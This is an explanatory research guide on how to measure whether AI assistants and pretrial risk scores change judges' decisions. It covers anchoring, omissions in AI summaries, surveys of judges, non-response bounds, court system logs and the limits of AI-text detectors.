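# How to find out whether AI assistance is changing judges' decisions in a court system

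## How AI enters judges' work and what it would mean for it to affect a decision

Judges in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly in two forms. A *judge assistant* uses a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search, summarise or draft for a judge or the judge's staff. A *risk score* is a number or category, computed from a defendant's record, that predicts missed court dates or new offences. A human judge still makes and signs the decision with either tool, but critics fear that judges come to favour the tool's first answer, that neither judges nor parties know what the tool left out or added, and that judges merely check a finished text instead of deliberating.

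To find out whether AI is changing judges' decisions in a particular court system, a researcher needs to know where AI output can reach the judge and what would count as an effect on a decision.

### A civil case from filing to signed judgment

Suppose a worker sues her employer for age discrimination. Both sides file papers, exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The employer then asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and attaches hundreds of pages of testimony. The judge reads the filings, holds a hearing, decides the motion and signs a written ruling.

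AI can be used before the judge opens the file. Schlegel's *The Order of Work*, a judge's plan for court technology, proposes automated checks of every filing for page limits, deadlines and citations. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes a later step, in which Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, feeds the filings into a tool and gets back a timeline of the case and a list of the parties' claims. His law clerks, the lawyers who assist him, would need half an hour to an hour to produce the same timeline.

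Judges use AI to search both the law and the record. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks Learned Hand, an AI assistant for judges, for the controlling authorities on a point of California law. Rodriguez searches the record. He told Wu that in a case like the worker's, he would upload everything and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. The tool's selection determines which pages the judge is likely to look at first, and perhaps which pages the judge sees at all.

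Summaries go further and replace the source text with a shorter one. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a trial over a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez loaded the record into a search tool called Merlin and used it to answer a question about curbside voting. Within seconds it produced an answer drawing on several witnesses' testimony, with each statement linked to the transcript. He used the answer as a starting point for finding evidence.

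AI can also suggest questions before a hearing. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, asks it what a judge should ask the parties in technical cases. She told the ABA Journal that "some of it is junk" (*How do judges use generative AI*), but she finds that weighing the suggestions helps her think. Rodriguez asks for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument.

The last point at which AI enters is drafting. Jessner, Rodriguez and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, all told Wu that they decide first, then have a tool draft text for them to edit. As they describe it, the process resembles older practice. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal (*Who or what is to blame*) that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk, have the clerk write a first draft, and then edit it, often extensively. Other tools reverse this order. In *AI Assistance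 for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that recommends whether a creditor's papers satisfy each legal requirement before court staff have reached a view.

These differences in timing matter when measuring influence. A chronology that arrives on the first day can shape everything the judge looks for afterwards. A draft that arrives after the decision can mainly change the wording, although judges sometimes change their minds while writing, and a fluent draft takes away that chance to reconsider. *Exposure* therefore means whether, and at what stage, AI output reached the person deciding the case, which can't be established just by showing that the court has a licence for the tool.

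### A bail hearing with a risk score

The best-studied risk score in American courts is probably the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions give to judges deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. In most places, staff look up nine factors before the hearing: the person's age and eight items of criminal history. According to *Pretrial readiness*, guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), each factor earns points, which convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

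*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge receives this material at the person's first court appearance and chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In Utah, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges made the first release decision from written information, with no hearing and no argument from either side. The judge logged into an online system and saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, if the trial had assigned the case to include it, the PSA.

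A researcher can reconstruct that decision almost completely. The judge receives the score once, in a fixed format, and Imai and colleagues obtained every document the judge saw. A judge assistant may contribute at six or seven points in a case, in free text that varies with the wording of each request. A researcher would need the requests, the uploaded files and the answers to reconstruct its role.

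Partly for this reason, the evidence on the two kinds of tool is very different. The trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) already gave a judge PSA scores in randomly selected cases, and its researchers call it the first real-world field experiment of its kind. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review a large literature on risk scores, which points to at most modest effects on decisions. They leave out search and drafting tools. They chose risk scores because it is comparatively easy to check whether a defendant came back to court, while the legal correctness of an opinion can't be checked in that way. Evidence on judge assistants is more recent and more limited, though it includes a notable randomised trial among judges in Pakistan.

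It would be a mistake to assume that the reassuring results for scores also apply to AI assistants. A judge can set aside a score of 4 out of 6 at a glance, but may rely on a ten-page summary for the facts needed to disagree with it.

### Three risks, with working definitions

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first number, answer or draft on the final decision, beyond what its merits justify. Suppose a judge in an injury case would have awarded $50,000 for pain and suffering based on the file alone, but awards $70,000 after reading a tool's draft that proposes $80,000. The extra $20,000 may reflect good judging if the draft pointed to a medical report the judge had overlooked, but it is anchoring if the draft added nothing but the figure.

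Rodriguez warns that a judge may unintentionally become "anchored" to a tool's response, and equates this with automation bias. Worledge and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely blindly on AI recommendations. The two are better treated as distinct, because a judge who checks every citation in the draft isn't relying on it blindly but may still award an amount closer to the draft's $80,000 than the evidence warrants.

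*Information asymmetry* is a gap in knowledge between the tool, the judge and the parties. For example, the judge cannot see what the tool omitted. The curbside-voting summaries that Rodriguez reprints contain a small instance of this. His intern, working from one witness on one day of trial, recorded that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. Merlin's answer drew on more witnesses but gave no duration. The waiting time could matter in a lawsuit about burdens on voters, and a judge who read only Merlin's longer, more polished answer would have no cue that it was missing. Rodriguez also noticed that an early test draft adopted the legal standard the plaintiffs had proposed, and he suspects this was simply because they had filed more briefs.

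Litigants may not know what an AI tool contributed to a decision, and so cannot respond to it. Mixon (2025), in *The invisible co-judge*, asks how litigants can persuade a court when they cannot see part of its reasoning. Judges can disclose their use of AI, as a federal appeals judge did in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. He documented at length his exchange with ChatGPT about whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and anyone can now criticise it. But Wu reports that judges do not publicly disclose all their AI use, and *JudgeGPT* (2026), a comparison of three jurisdictions, describes courts as integrating AI "quietly". For risk scores, by contrast, APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tell courts to print all nine factor results and all three scores on every assessment report. In 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with invented quotations and other errors, which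 they attributed to a clerk's and an intern's use of AI. Lawyers in the cases caught the mistakes because they were visible in the rulings, but when an AI tool leaves something out, the ruling contains no visible error for lawyers to catch.

*Workflow compression* occurs when judges and clerks skip or shorten steps in deciding a case because the tool gives them a nearly finished product early. Scheindlin describes a practice in which the judge and clerk talk through each issue before anyone writes. If a draft ruling arrives with the file, they may never have that conversation, and the judge may start by correcting the tool's draft. Saved time alone is not evidence of workflow compression, since a tool can spare a clerk an hour of typing dates into a table without reducing how much thought goes into the case.

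One document can set off all three mechanisms. Suppose that a draft granting summary judgment to the employer reaches the judge before she has read the depositions. The draft proposes an outcome, omits a supervisor's remark about "fresh blood", and replaces her talk with the clerk. The risks also reinforce each other, because a judge who skips the depositions loses her best chance of noticing the missing remark. A researcher who compares rulings with and without the draft could find that it mattered but still not know which mechanism was at work.

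These are working labels, and no standard source appears to define them as a set. The nearest match is probably *The art of judging in the era of AI*, a column by a California judge (Schwartz, 2026). She coins the term "discretion flattening" for AI analysis that narrows the space in which a judge should exercise independent judgment. She also describes judges as "anchored" to the tool's framing and considerations as "compressed" into a clean line of argument. Her compression concerns the range of options in the judge's mind, whereas workflow compression concerns the steps in handling a case, so either could occur in a court without the other.

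### Two possible decisions, one of them never seen

The word "affect" needs a definition too. The *effect on a decision* is the difference between the decision made with AI output and the one the same judge would have made in the same case without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues supply a notation for this. For case *i*, let D*ᵢ*(1) stand for the judge's decision with the AI recommendation and D*ᵢ*(0) for the decision without it. The effect is then

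D*ᵢ*(1) − D*ᵢ*(0).

In a bail case, if cash bail counts as 1 and a signature bond as 0, an effect of 1 means that the recommendation changed the decision from a signature bond to cash bail. An effect of −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that the judge would have made the same decision with or without the recommendation. For a damages award, the effect is a sum of money, which is $20,000 in the injury example.

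Only one of the two decisions ever occurs. If the judge saw the recommendation, the judge never made decision D*ᵢ*(0). Asking the judge to set the recommendation aside and decide again does not recover that decision, because the judge has already seen the recommendation. Asking a colleague does not recover it either, because judges differ. Researchers can instead compare groups of cases that are alike except for exposure, most convincingly when cases were randomly assigned to receive the AI output. This comparison gives an average effect, which can hide changes in opposite directions. If a tool moved 50 defendants in a thousand from a signature bond to cash bail and another 50 from cash bail to a signature bond, the average effect would be zero even though 100 decisions had changed.

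Comparing a judge's decision with the one they would have made without the tool also requires specifying what the tool replaced. Schwartz anticipates the objection that a forceful brief or a clerk's persuasive memo can narrow a judge's view just as much, and Rodriguez points out that judges and clerks could always copy the winning side's brief. Both are right that judging without AI was never free of outside influence. A judge with two clerks who adopts an AI assistant replaces one kind of help with another. In a court where judges have no clerks, a judge without the tool's summary might read the file hurriedly or not at all.

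### Why judges cannot report the missing decision

A quick way to investigate AI's effect on decisions is to ask judges, and those who use these tools are often frank about it. Rodriguez, for example, calls the AI "just an extra set of eyes". A judge can report accurately which tool she opened, when, and what she did with the answer. But even a sincere judge can only estimate what ruling she would have written without it, and there is reason to think that people make such estimates badly.

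*First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so. Participants did not think of themselves as especially trusting, and the summaries often swayed them even when they had marked those summaries as unhelpful. This casts doubt on the common assurance that sceptical users are safe. Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether AI has misled them. Schwartz cites experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School in which working with AI made participants more confident even after it had given them wrong advice.

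Judges may not misread themselves to the same degree, since their training may help them. In a large sample of American trial judges, Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009) found that judges carry the same kinds of implicit bias as other people, that these biases can influence their judgment, and that judges can compensate when sufficiently motivated. A judge on guard against a tool may therefore overcorrect and rule against its suggestion more often than she otherwise would, and she could be as unaware of this as of being influenced to follow it. Self-reports remain useful for establishing exposure, but they cannot supply D*ᵢ*(0).

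### Use, influence and harm

Public argument about AI in courts tends to conflate three questions: whether a judge used AI, whether it changed the decision, and whether it made the decision worse. Each needs its own evidence. For example, Wu reports that more than 60% of 112 federal judges in a survey had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, but this figure doesn't show whether AI changed their decisions or made them worse.

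A judge can use an AI tool without it affecting the decision. Rodriguez asked Merlin for test drafts only after he had published his own findings on the free-speech claims in the election case, and he kept the published order out of the tool's files. Judge and tool both applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech. The tool could not have influenced his findings, though a reader who compared the texts without knowing the dates might suspect that it had. Had the draft come first, the texts might have agreed just as closely, and nobody could have told from the agreement whether the draft had mattered.

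AI can also influence a decision without harming it, as debt collection cases in Los Angeles illustrate. When a company that has bought old debts sues and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Court attorneys have on average about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such judgments and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a suit filed after the four-year time limit. Suppose an AI assistant flags that the last payment was made five years before the suit, and a judge who would otherwise have signed the judgment refuses. The AI output would have improved the decision, but a study that counted every changed ruling as harm would misclassify it.

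The example works because the time limit gives a clear standard, which much of judging lacks. Schwartz stresses that the law often permits more than one outcome, and that a tool can steer a judge from one defensible result to another without either making an error. That influence is still measurable, since awards or outcomes shift, but there is no obvious standard for calling an individual decision worse. Harm may then show up only across many cases, if judges who used to weigh the same factors differently all begin to weigh them as the tool does. Some would count that as a gain in consistency. Even if the ruling was right, a party who never had the chance to answer what the tool contributed has a complaint about procedure.

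In a court's own records, too, every pattern that suggests one of the three risks can also arise when nothing has gone wrong. Each risk therefore needs a test that would give different results in the two cases.

| Risk | Pattern it predicts | Innocent explanation of the same pattern | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Final awards or outcomes lie close to the tool's first figure or draft | Tool and judge worked from the same file and the same law, and both reached a sound answer | Give judges one file with a tool figure that researchers set high or low at random, with the same supporting reasons, and see whether awards follow the figure |
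| Information asymmetry (judge's side) | Rulings pass over evidence that the tool's summary omitted | The evidence was minor, and a judge who read the whole file would have passed over it too | Put a decisive fact in the file, include it in the summary for a random half of the judges, and compare their rulings |
| Information asymmetry (parties' side) | Parties almost never challenge what the tool contributed | They would have had nothing to object to | Show the parties the output before judgment in randomly chosen cases and count the well-founded corrections |
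| Workflow compression | Rulings come sooner and differ little from the tool's draft | The tool saved typing and searching, and the judge deliberated as before | In closed or mock cases, release the draft at random before or after the judge records a provisional decision, then compare the steps taken and the planted errors caught |

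## Finding out which judges use AI, through surveys, disclosures and system logs

To compare decisions made with and without AI, a researcher has to know which cases involved AI. Misclassifying them can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a drafting tool raises the rate at which judges grant summary judgment by 10 percentage points in the cases where they use it. Judges in one court use the tool in 30% of cases. The neighbouring court hasn't bought it, but judges there use a chatbot with the same effect, on their own accounts, in 10% of cases. If the researcher treats every case in the first court as decided with AI and every case in the second as decided without it, she will measure a difference of 10 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 2 percentage points, and may well conclude that the tool has almost no effect.

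Sources on judges' exposure to AI differ mainly in how closely they can link that exposure to a particular case. A survey gives, at best, the share of judges who use AI, whereas a system log can show that a particular judge had a particular summary on screen the day before a hearing.

### The survey of federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best survey so far, and is the source of the 60% figure that Wu reports. The researchers, based mainly at Northwestern University, compiled a list of 1,738 active federal judges and drew a stratified random sample. They selected about 29% of the judges in each of four groups (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals), so that each group was represented in proportion to its size. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute questionnaire to the 502 selected judges, and 112 replied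 (22.3%).

The questionnaire listed twelve tools by name. Sixty-nine judges (61.6%) had used at least one of them in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common were the AI features of the legal research database Westlaw (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%).

In the survey, 30.0% of judges reported using AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% reported using it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. AI helped "inform decisions" for 4.5% of judges, and 1.8%, or two of the 110, said they used it to "make decisions". If these answers are right, federal chambers use AI mostly for research, so a study that looked only at drafting would miss most of the use.

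Fifteen judges, however, named a tool they used and then, two questions later, ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Three of them had reported using a tool every week. Without these fifteen, the number of users falls from 69 to 54, or just under half of those who answered the question on tasks. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the contradiction was an oversight or reflected infrequent use. Some judges may also not think of an AI feature inside a familiar database as AI, and the survey deliberately didn't define the term. One respondent asked whether text prediction counted, and another reported looking at Google's Gemini "when it pops up". A third respondent used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did.

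Asking judges about a specific ruling would probably work better than asking whether they use AI. A survey could ask, "For the last ruling you signed, did you see an AI-generated summary, answer or draft before you decided?" Judges could then report their exposure directly, without having to decide whether they count as AI users.

Chambers' policies are a poor substitute for such a question. Among the judges, 25.9% permitted their staff to use AI, 7.4% permitted and encouraged it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. But one judge in the "prohibited" group lets clerks use AI for research on Westlaw, while one who encourages AI has a firm rule against letting it generate the content of orders. A researcher who inferred AI use from these policies could wrongly code the first chambers as unexposed to AI and the second as exposed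 to AI drafts.

### What the silent judges could change

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That figure covers random sampling error and is valid only if the judges who replied resemble those who didn't. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ, because judges who like AI may have been keener to answer a survey about it, or judges who use it may have preferred not to reply.

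Without the assumption, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of AI users in the sample, called the *non-response bounds*. The survey found 69 users, and 390 of the 502 sampled judges did not reply. If none of the 390 uses AI, the share is 69/502, or 13.7%. If all of them do, it is (69 + 390)/502, or 91.4%. A researcher can do the same calculation for each type of court by working out the number of users from the published percentages.

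| Court | Judges emailed | Replies | Users among them | Lowest possible share of users | Highest possible share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 20 | 21.7% | 88.0% |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 20 | 11.3% | 93.2% |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23 | 12.6% | 89.0% |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 6 | 11.8% | 100% |
| All | 502 | 112 | 69 | 13.7% | 91.4% |

The replies alone could be badly misleading, as the appeals row shows. All six appellate judges who answered had used some AI tool, and generalizing from them would imply that every federal appeals judge uses AI. Jaitley and colleagues rightly treat those six replies as anecdotal.

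These ranges show how much the 61.6% depends on an assumption about the judges who didn't reply, though the true figure is unlikely to be close to either end. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of judges who didn't reply, so a survey would need answers from at least 80% of its sample to bring them within 20 points of each other.

It takes less work to follow up intensively with only a few of the judges who didn't respond. If the researchers had telephoned 78 of the 390, picked at random, they might have persuaded 60 to answer, of whom 24 used AI. The share of users among the 78 would then be between 24/78 and 42/78, depending on how many of the 18 who still refused used AI. Applying that range to all 390 would put the overall share between 37.6% and 55.6%, plus some sampling error, and narrow the gap from 78 points to 18.

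Researchers can also compare judges who answered at once with those who answered only after a reminder, assuming that late repliers resemble those who never reply. That assumption is plausible but unproven, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the phone calls would be. Usage records from a court's software would help more, even if they showed only a single total without names.

### San Diego and other countries

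Yvonne Campos, a judge of the San Diego County Superior Court, surveyed her colleagues and described the results at a Stanford conference in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026), she estimated that 10% to 12% of the bench of 135 judges and one commissioner responded. That is around 15 people. Because the rest could have answered either way, the possible share of the whole bench answering "yes" to any yes-or-no question spans almost 90 percentage points. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, adds that most judges were unwilling to discuss their AI use, so nonresponse may be related to AI use.

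The San Diego survey found uses of AI that a researcher might not have thought to ask about, though it can't show how many judges use AI. Some judges have Claude check the arithmetic in child support orders. Others use Gemini or ChatGPT for quick legal research because CoCounsel, a specialised legal tool, can take ten minutes to answer. In the federal survey, only one judge in 112 had used Claude, and only rarely. A questionnaire or log designed around federal judges' habits could therefore miss much of the AI use in a busy state court.

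A judiciary can get a far higher response rate. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists a Judicial Attitude Survey in England and Wales in which 94% of salaried judges took part. At that rate, the lower and upper bounds on the share of judges using AI would be only 6 points apart. The paper reports that the judges' attitude was open but cautious, so a question about actual use in the same survey would be very valuable. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) cites a representative survey in Portugal whose respondents were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks. It also cites a 2024 UNESCO survey as evidence that judges, prosecutors and lawyers around the world have begun using chatbots, including to draft decisions. Attitudes and scattered reports of use are useful background, but they can't be used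 to identify which of a court's cases were exposed to AI.

### Asking about conduct that judges may not admit

Judges who do reply may not tell the truth. Jaitley and colleagues point out that judges might underreport their use of AI if they see it as a threat to judicial tradition, or overreport it if they see it as a sign of being up to date. Their survey promised confidentiality but collected email addresses, and one of its five authors was Judge Rodriguez, a colleague of the respondents. Only the Northwestern researchers could see the raw replies. This was a sensible safeguard, but respondents had to trust that it would be followed.

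Two established survey methods let judges answer without revealing whether they use AI. One is the *list experiment*, in which researchers randomly divide judges into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I held a hearing by video last month", and reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four plus "I used a chatbot while preparing a ruling last month". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference implies that 30% of judges used a chatbot. An individual answer reveals that a judge used a chatbot only if all five statements are reported as true, so the harmless statements should rarely all apply to the same person.

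The drawback of a list experiment is that its estimates are noisy. If judges' counts typically vary by about one item, 112 replies give a margin of error of roughly 37 percentage points, which makes the result almost useless. With replies from all 1,738 federal judges, the margin would still be about 9 points.

*Randomised response* costs less precision. Each judge privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. On a 1 the judge must say yes, on a 6 the judge must say no, and on anything else the judge answers truthfully. If *p* is the true share of users, the expected share of yes answers *y* is

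*y* = 1/6 + (2/3)*p*, so *p* = (*y* − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

If 40% of judges answer "yes", the estimated true share is 35%. With 112 replies, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 9 for a direct question. But some judges may refuse to give a false "yes" when the die roll requires it, particularly because their profession values candour so highly, and each refusal lowers the estimate.

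Neither method corrects for judges who don't return the questionnaire. Both also estimate the rate of AI use in a group without identifying which judges used it or in which cases, so they are better for checking whether an ordinary survey understates use than for building a treated group.

### Interviews and voluntary disclosure

Researchers often don't know what to ask judges, and interviews can help. Solovey and colleagues held three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. The first group described the work of judging, and the later groups added to the list, producing ten categories of task that a survey or log could use. The discussions also showed that a judge's exposure to AI depends on their working habits. One judge may get a chronology from a human assistant but goes back to the individual documents when writing the judgment. If software produced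 the chronology instead, that judge would still see the underlying evidence, but a judge who relied on the chronology alone would not.

Interviews can also reveal that a tool a court has officially introduced plays little part in decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of Pennsylvania judges and the state's sentencing risk score, describes their response in its subtitle as "judicial resistance". Its interview guide covers each judge's sentencing process as well as their experience with the tool. Asking about the process is good practice because it can show whether a judge mentions the score without prompting.

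Interviews can't show what share of judges use AI. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* reports 13 interviews, held in October and November 2025, with judges from ten states. All of them were using generative AI, as expected, because the researchers had chosen them as early adopters. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* calls the project a "survey" in which every judge reported using AI, and a reader could easily mistake that for a finding about judges in general.

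Voluntary disclosures have a similar bias towards enthusiasts, though they can be much more specific. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference that he had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) quotes him calling himself "a little bit of a power user compared to others". His account shows at what stage of the case he used AI, which the ruling itself might not reveal. The case name and date would also let researchers identify the case.

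A researcher can use cases in which the judge disclosed using AI as a treated group, but can't use the remaining cases as a comparison group, because judges who say nothing may also have used AI. The disclosed cases also aren't typical of AI use, because a judge who talks publicly about using AI has probably thought more carefully about it than one who doesn't.

### Staff use and the orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

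Some undisclosed AI use comes to light through errors in rulings. The two faulty federal rulings of 2025 came from the chambers of Judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, a law student interning for Neals used ChatGPT for legal research. Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant, and Wingate's order referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case.

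Both judges withdrew the rulings, which they at first described as clerical errors (Above the Law, *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions*, 2025). They disclosed the AI use in October 2025 only because Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask. Both replied that the decisions had skipped their chambers' usual review (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025).

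Counting such scandals is a bad way to estimate AI use. If one AI-assisted order in 200 contained an invented quotation and lawyers caught half of these, two exposed orders would imply about 800 AI-assisted orders in total. If the error rate were one in 2,000, they would imply about 8,000. Nobody knows the error rate, and good checking within chambers would lower it without changing how often staff use AI.

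The two cases are more useful as evidence about whom to survey. Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards* summarises Neals's letter as saying that the intern used AI without authorisation or disclosure, against chambers and law school policy. If so, a judge in his position who was surveyed before the errors surfaced would have sincerely reported no AI use in chambers.

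The federal survey relied on judges to report their staff's AI use. Judges reported more use by others in chambers than by themselves, with 39.8% saying that staff used AI for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think the real figure is more likely to be higher than lower. Some judges didn't know whether their staff used AI. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the memo were fake, and the judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used.

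Clerks and interns therefore need their own questionnaire, which they should be able to return without the judge seeing it. They may have more reason than judges to hide their AI use, as one judge wrote that staff caught using it would probably lose their jobs. Randomised response is likely to be most useful for this group, particularly in chambers with a formal ban. If the questionnaires carry a chambers code, researchers can also count the chambers where the judge reports no AI use but a clerk reports some, which gives a direct estimate of how often judges are unaware of AI use in their chambers. Only the researchers should have access to the code, because a chambers may have only two or three clerks, who could otherwise be identified.

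### Contracts and system logs

Procurement records show when a court made a tool available, to whom, and for which tasks. For example, Daily Journal reports that the Los Angeles court recently signed a pilot agreement with the company behind Learned Hand. The date is useful for later comparisons because judges could not have used the court's own copy of the tool before then. But a contract alone doesn't prove that judges used the tool, and it doesn't cover personal accounts or AI features added to a research database the court already pays for. One federal judge wrote that the judiciary's approved AI tools were "basically nil" but used those in Westlaw anyway.

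Contracts are more informative where the tool is built into routine case handling. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence* describes a system in the courts of Shenzhen, China, that covers 85 steps in handling a case and almost all civil and commercial cases. A researcher there could assume that nearly every case is exposed to AI in some way, but would have almost no unexposed cases for comparison. She would need to know which of the 85 steps produced output that reached the judge in each case.

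To link an AI output to a case, the person who read it and the time they read it, a researcher needs a system log. Six fields in the log would be enough for most purposes.

| Field | What the system should record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | The docket number, attached automatically when someone opens the tool from the case file | Links the output to hearings, rulings and appeals |
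| User | A code for the person, with their role | Separates what the judge opened from what a clerk or intern opened |
| Time | When the user made the request and when they opened the answer | Places exposure before or after the hearing, the decision and the signature |
| Task | Search, summary, hearing questions or draft, with the wording of the request | Separates kinds of exposure that may have different effects |
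| Output shown | The full text as displayed, the tool's version and the files it drew on | Lets researchers look for omissions, since the same request may bring a different answer next month |
| Text kept | Passages of the output that survive in the signed ruling | Shows how much wording came from the tool, though not whether it changed the result |

The system should also record that logging was working on days when nobody used the AI. Otherwise, a blank entry could mean either no use or a broken log. If a clerk reads an AI summary and passes its contents to the judge in a memo, the log records only the clerk's use. To catch some of these cases, the court could ask judges a short question when they sign a decision: did AI output go into any of the materials they relied on? This works only if staff tell the judge when they have used AI.

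Court logs don't record a judge's use of a chatbot on their own phone. To find such use, researchers must rely on surveys or on detectors, which are software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They can check the survey answers by surveying judges whose use of an official tool has been logged. If a quarter of those judges deny having used the tool, researchers have good reason to distrust denials about personal accounts too.

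### Privilege and judicial independence

A full log of a judge's AI use would reveal more than almost any record that courts keep now. It might show that a judge asked for a draft ruling in an employer's favour three days before the hearing. The judge could have been testing the argument or could have already decided the case. Many legal systems protect judges' private deliberations, including conversations with clerks, from disclosure. It may be unclear whether this privilege covers requests to an AI tool, and a losing party would have a strong incentive to find out.

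Court leaders and politicians, as well as litigants, could use the log to threaten judges' independence. A chief judge could use it to rank colleagues by speed, and a legislature could demand it. Grassley's letters to Neals and Wingate concerned orders with obvious errors, but the next inquiry might concern rulings that a politician merely dislikes. Judges already worry about this kind of exposure. Campos said that her colleagues "very much want to own their own prompts", and a judge in the UK focus groups feared that search and conversation histories might not stay private. A court that ignores these worries will probably also get worse data, because judges who fear the official tool's log can switch to a private account that the court doesn't log.

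Some protections barely limit what researchers can learn. The court can keep the text of requests and answers on its own servers, separate from the record of who used which tool and when, and release the text for research only after a case has ended and the time for appeal has passed. Researchers can answer many questions about exposure from the usage record alone. Before logging begins, the court can adopt a written rule that forbids using the data for discipline, promotion or performance review, and a committee of judges can decide which studies to allow.

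Replacing judges' names with codes doesn't conceal their identities if the log includes case numbers, because anyone can look up a case's judge in the public docket. Court staff would have to link the log to the case outcomes themselves, remove the case numbers, and give researchers only the combined file. In a court with four judges, a judge may still be identifiable by caseload or specialty, so researchers may have to settle for figures pooled across several courts.

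## Estimating AI use from the text of judgments

Some of a chatbot's wording may remain in a ruling even if the court didn't log its use and the clerk didn't mention it in a survey. Most courts publish at least some of their rulings, so a researcher can search them for machine-written text without any judge's cooperation, and can also examine rulings from before chatbots existed.

A researcher can run each ruling through a detector, or estimate the share of text across thousands of rulings that came from a language model, without identifying which rulings contain it. Legal prose causes problems for both methods.

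### Scoring a single ruling

Developers usually build a detector by training a model on texts by people and texts by machines until it can tell them apart. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used a commercial detector, Pangram, in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. Pangram splits a document into short windows, classifies each window and returns the fraction of the document it classifies as AI-written.

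A researcher then has to choose a cut-off for this score to decide which rulings count as AI. *IdeaLens* (2026), which compares several detectors, sets most of its cut-offs so that a detector wrongly flags 1% of a set of 80,000 human-written documents. Pangram 4 divides a text into AI-written, AI-assisted and human parts, and *IdeaLens* counts the text as AI if the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. By that rule, a ruling that is 30% AI-written and 30% AI-assisted scores 0.45 and counts as human, although AI contributed to 60% of it. Detecting any AI contribution would require a lower cut-off.

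Lowering the cut-off also produces more false alarms. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines the false negative rate as the proportion of AI text that a detector classifies as human, and the false positive rate as the proportion of human text that it classifies as AI. *Sensitivity* is 1 minus the false negative rate, and *specificity* is 1 minus the false positive rate.

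A detector's error rates can vary greatly with the kind of text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports a test of seven widely used detectors. They were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders but misclassified as AI-written more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The detectors flagged far fewer of the exam essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, which suggests that plain wording had caused the false positives. These were early detectors, and newer ones may do better.

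Editing makes detectors miss AI-written text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. A clerk who reworks a chatbot's draft into the judge's usual style is also paraphrasing it, though not to evade detection.

### Estimating the share across many rulings

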